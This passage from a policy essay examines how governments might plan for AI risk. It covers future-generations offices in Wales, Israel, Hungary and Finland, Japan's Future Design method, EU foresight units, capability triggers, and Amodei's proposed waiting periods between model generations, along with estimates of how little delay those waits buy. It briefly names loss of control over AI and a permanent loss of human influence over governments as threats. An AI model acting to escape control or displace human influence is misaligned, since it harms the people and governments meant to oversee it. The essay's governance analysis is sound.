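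AI is harder to plan for than any of these dangers, at least in that it changes faster. The sea rises by about 2 centimetres in the six years between the Dutch programme's reviews, while AI models advanced from the UK AI Security Institute's easy test network to its hardest in less than eight months.

Private companies also control most AI technology. Power companies own Onkalo, Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel, but they cannot bury any fuel there until a public regulator has inspected the site. AI companies do not publish much of their evidence about how fast their research is moving, whereas anyone can look up the sea level in the Netherlands.

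Finally, AI has no long record of disasters to learn from. Dutch engineers have tide measurements going back centuries, and British pandemic planners had three pandemics in a hundred years, plus SARS, which they took as the model for every new disease that wasn't influenza. Officials preparing for a loss of control over AI have no past case, so they may be tempted to plan for a larger version of whatever goes wrong first.

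## Can an institution be made to look further ahead?

The Dutch flood commissioner deals only with water, but several countries have created an office to defend the interests of future people in general. Wales has examined its own in detail. In 2015 its parliament, the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The Act requires councils, health boards and other public bodies to weigh long-term needs against short-term ones, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work.

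Wales's Future Generations Commissioner can investigate public bodies but cannot make them follow the resulting recommendations, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a Senedd committee's review of the first ten years of the Well-being of Future Generations Act. Investigation is the commissioner's strongest power, and it only requires a body to supply evidence and reply to the recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used this power twice, and her successor, Derek Walker, has not used it. Howe said the threat of an investigation sometimes got results. But investigations are expensive, commissioners depend on ministers for the money, and an accounting rule stops the office from saving up for one. The office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

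It is hard to name a decision that the act changed. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport that Howe had opposed. His reasons were the cost and the environmental damage, and a government could have cancelled the road for those reasons without the act. Howe and other witnesses told the committee that they could seldom prove the act had changed a decision. Nobody has yet used the act to overturn a public body's decision in court.

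The act also lets public bodies choose how far ahead to look. Some set objectives for more than a decade and others for five years or less, sometimes to fit the political cycle. The Vale of Glamorgan's council complained that preparing the required assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. Audit Wales, the public spending watchdog, found good examples but no system-wide change. It urged the Welsh Government to find better ways to encourage spending on prevention, but ministers rejected the recommendation.

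### Two offices that did not last

Israel and Hungary gave their offices more power than Wales did, and Finland gave its own less.

| Office | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could hold up a bill while preparing an opinion on it | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and abolished the post in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Could investigate complaints and press authorities to suspend harmful projects | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012 |
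| Wales's commissioner, 2016 | Can investigate, but recommendations do not bind anyone | Still in place |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Replies to the government's report on the future, but seldom handles bills | Permanent since 2000 |

Politicians appear to keep these offices only while the offices are weak. Two researchers, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor McKillop, warned the Senedd committee of this. They said Israel abolished its commissioner's post after a single term because the commissioner had the power to delay laws.

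Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's fits it badly, because a new constitution there merged several ombudsmen into one office, and future generations were not the only group to lose an independent defender. The Welsh Language Commissioner is also a counterexample, since it sets and enforces legal standards and has survived complaints from the bodies concerned under several governments. Unlike Welsh speakers, people who have not been born can't vote against a party that abolishes their commissioner, so an office that defends them may need some other group that would object to losing it.

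Finland's committee has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps because its members are members of parliament. The government has to send parliament a report on the future once each term, and the committee responds to it. This gives politicians a regular occasion to discuss the long term, but it doesn't oblige them to spend anything on it. In *Long-term Risks and Future Generations*, Alemanno counts Finland and Wales among the leaders in this kind of reform but finds that such initiatives remain on the margins.

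These offices are also less suited to near-term AI risks. Most of the people whom AI could harm in the next five years are alive today, and many of them vote. A minister who ignores a danger expected in 2029 is neglecting present citizens, so a commissioner for future generations has no special standing to object. The case for such a commissioner is stronger for harms that build slowly, such as a permanent loss of human influence over governments.

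### Asking somebody to speak for 2060

An easier option is to keep existing institutions but change who speaks at their meetings. In Future Design, a method developed in Japan, some participants play people from the future and negotiate with the rest. School of International Futures' *The Promise of Future Design* presents the method as a way to help politicians consider people who cannot state their own preferences.

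Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea with a laboratory game. Groups of three played in sequence, each representing a generation. The first group could take about $36 or about $27 to share among its members. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both amounts fell by $9 for the next group. If every group did so, the fifth would have nothing left to take.

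Among ordinary groups, 28 per cent took the smaller sum. When the researchers asked one of the three members to speak for later generations, 60 per cent took it. That is a large effect for such a small change, but taking the smaller sum cost each person only about $3. Participants may also have guessed from the instruction what the researchers hoped to see.

Towns have since tried the method on real decisions. In 2015 Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, asked some residents to plan as present inhabitants and others as people living there in 2060. When the two groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they chose came from the 2060 group. Residents in later exercises there supported higher water charges to pay for replacing old pipes. The town had no comparison group, though, so some residents might have accepted higher charges after any long discussion of the pipes.

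An American trial shows the problem of scale. 98.3 FM The Word's *What happens when a town governs from the future?* describes a retreat at which 56 people, from high-school students to local officials, debated a $10 billion climate bond on California's ballot. Participants mostly praised the mix of ages. However strongly the exercise affected them, they would have been a tiny fraction of the state's voters.

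So the method makes more sense for committees than for electorates. A finance ministry could ask one official to argue for 2036 whenever it divides a safety budget. But the people who spoke for 2060 in Yahaba knew roughly what a water pipe would be for in 45 years. An official speaking for 2036 about AI would have to guess what the systems can do and who controls them, and might just argue for whatever worries people today.

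### People with time to look

Some institutions look only a short way ahead because their staff are busy. In a July 2025 statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, independent experts who had led the drafting of part of the EU's AI Code made this complaint about the AI Office. They praised the staff but said urgent deadlines kept them fully occupied, so it was "nobody's job" to study the most advanced AI and work out what it meant for the office. They proposed a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on such systems.

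The proposal was only a recommendation. The AI Act does provide for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. But panel members have other jobs, and an alert about a particular model comes later than a warning about models nobody has trained yet.

Hiring will probably be the hardest part. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which seeks out specialists and pays them far more than ordinary civil servants. Each specialist who joins a foresight unit leaves one fewer for enforcement. An office already missing deadlines might reasonably fill the enforcement jobs first, and would then never create the unit.

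The chairs also suggested reviewing their chapter about every two years, a long interval at AI's present pace, and allowing emergency updates only very rarely. A foresight unit would be most useful here if it could start a review early. Without that power, it might keep repeating the same warning, as the British scientific adviser did about pandemic planning.

### Triggers instead of dates

An institution can also prepare without predicting when a danger will arrive, by tying its plan to a trigger instead of a date. A government could commit to start work on a safeguard once a model can, for example, break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, rather than promise to finish the safeguard by the end of 2028. AI companies' capability thresholds and the Dutch engineers' sea levels both work this way.

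Triggers avoid the main weakness of dates, which is that forecasts change quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how forecasters responded to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The most bullish of them had given a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027. A government working to the older date would have to rewrite its schedule, but a trigger based on what models can do would need no revision.

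But a trigger protects people only if it gives enough warning. Suppose a government's trigger goes off one year before attackers can use AI to shut down hospitals, and the safeguard takes three years and £300 million to put in place. Hospitals would be exposed for two years. If attacks cost an average of £500 million a year, the loss would be £1 billion, even though the trigger worked as designed.

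One fix is to set the trigger at a lower level of AI ability, so that it is met two years earlier. The signs of danger are weaker at that point, so the government will sometimes build a safeguard against a danger that never comes. Suppose half of its alarms are false.

The other repair is to keep the trigger but do the slow work in advance. The first two years are spent on design, legal powers and training, and cost £60 million of the £300 million. After that, the government pays £10 million a year to keep the plans and the staff up to date. When the trigger goes off, only one year of work is left.

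| Plan | Years exposed | Loss from attacks | Extra cost for each real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original trigger | 2 | £1 billion | None |
| Set the trigger two years earlier | 0 | None | £300 million for a false alarm |
| Do two years of work in advance | 0 | None | £10 million for each year of waiting |

Advance work is the cheaper repair if the design stays useful and the government waits no more than thirty years. If new models made the design obsolete every three years, a ten-year wait would require three new designs at £60 million each, plus £100 million of upkeep. The total of £280 million is almost as much as a false alarm costs. If the danger never arrives, the government will have paid for a plan it doesn't use.

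Faster progress also undermines the earlier trigger more than it undermines the advance work. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, the earlier trigger gives 18 months' warning instead of three years, so the full three-year safeguard is 18 months late. The later trigger gives six months' warning, but the advance work has left only one year of work to do, so the safeguard is six months late. A government that is unsure how fast AI will improve therefore has another reason to shorten the work that remains.

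Triggers can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs of the European Commission's safety chapter drafted their rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. If hundreds of models trigger a response, officials will probably handle each one less carefully. They can raise the threshold, but a threshold based on computing power will still miss a dangerous model trained very efficiently.

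It is already too late to set a trigger for some safeguards. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, work on a safeguard that takes three years should have started by 2024.

### Buying time by slowing AI down

If a safeguard won't be ready in time, the remaining option is to delay the danger it is meant to address. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a delay in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers need to study.

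The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law to slow AI progress. Its most specific proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop a cycle in which each model immediately starts to build a better one. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

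A 60-day wait for each model delays dangerous AI by less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the delay to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence.

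| Wait after each model | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are the middle of a very wide range and are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

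Still, a delay of about four months is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. On Gould and Bostock's figures, going from a 14-day to a 60-day wait adds 46 days of waiting and 89 days of delay. If longer waits kept adding time at that rate, companies would have to wait about six months after each model to gain one year, and about a year to gain two. (This is a rough extrapolation, and a model that has to wait a year might be obsolete before anyone could use it.)

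### What fits into a wait?

A waiting period gives staff time to examine a new model before it does any research. It also delays later dangers, which gives people building slower safeguards a little more time.

For examining a model, the length of the wait is what counts. Some recent examples give an idea of what would fit.

| Work | Time it took or will take | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
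| US government's early access to a model before release | Up to 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's prototype of an isolated research environment | About 6 months | No | No | No |
| First audits under the Illinois law | 18 months or more after signing | No | No | No |

A 90-day wait is long enough for a serious outside study if evaluators are ready to start on the first day. In 14 days, a company can run its existing tests and fix the problems it finds, but it would struggle to design a new test.

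For slower safeguards, the total delay matters more than any single wait. A four-month delay is long enough for a safeguard that would otherwise be two months late, but one that would be two years late would still leave people exposed for 20 months. Waiting periods of this length therefore cannot replace starting the slow work early.

Anthropic's other delay shows how much a company can do in a few weeks. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wrote that moving staff to security work had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reported. That is a useful result, but the count doesn't measure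 how serious the issues were, and many may have been minor.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Anthropic's rivals and its own researchers keep working during the delay. Anthropic may therefore lose six weeks against its rivals while dangerous abilities arrive only a few days later.

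### How much slowing would be enough?

Some critics want far more than a 14-day wait for each generation of models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that nobody could stop AI after six more generations. Six such waits would add up to only 84 days, and Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland supports waiting periods as practice for something stricter, but thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

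Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is largely about how long researchers need to learn to align much stronger models. If they need a year or two, America might be able to slow down that much and stay ahead. If they need ten, no country's lead would be long enough, and only an international agreement would work. Nobody has a reliable estimate, so neither side can prove its case. But a plan that works only if two years is enough should include some preparation for needing longer, and the second essay offers little on international agreement.

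Another objection is about who sets the wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. The leading company gains if everyone slows down. That is a reason to distrust a wait that companies set for themselves, but a weaker reason to distrust a legal minimum that an independent agency can lengthen.

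Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability can make a company look further ahead without anyone setting a planning horizon, because the company may have to pay for harm that appears years after a release. The EU's new strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026 and cover software, generally allow claims for ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. But a victim has to connect the harm to a product, which is difficult for most slow-building harms, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

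A legal waiting period would also take time to set up. After Congress passed a law, an agency would have to define which models count as much more capable and find a way to check what companies use them for. The first required wait, like the limits on growth in the draft SAFE AI Act, might therefore begin only after AI could already replace human researchers.
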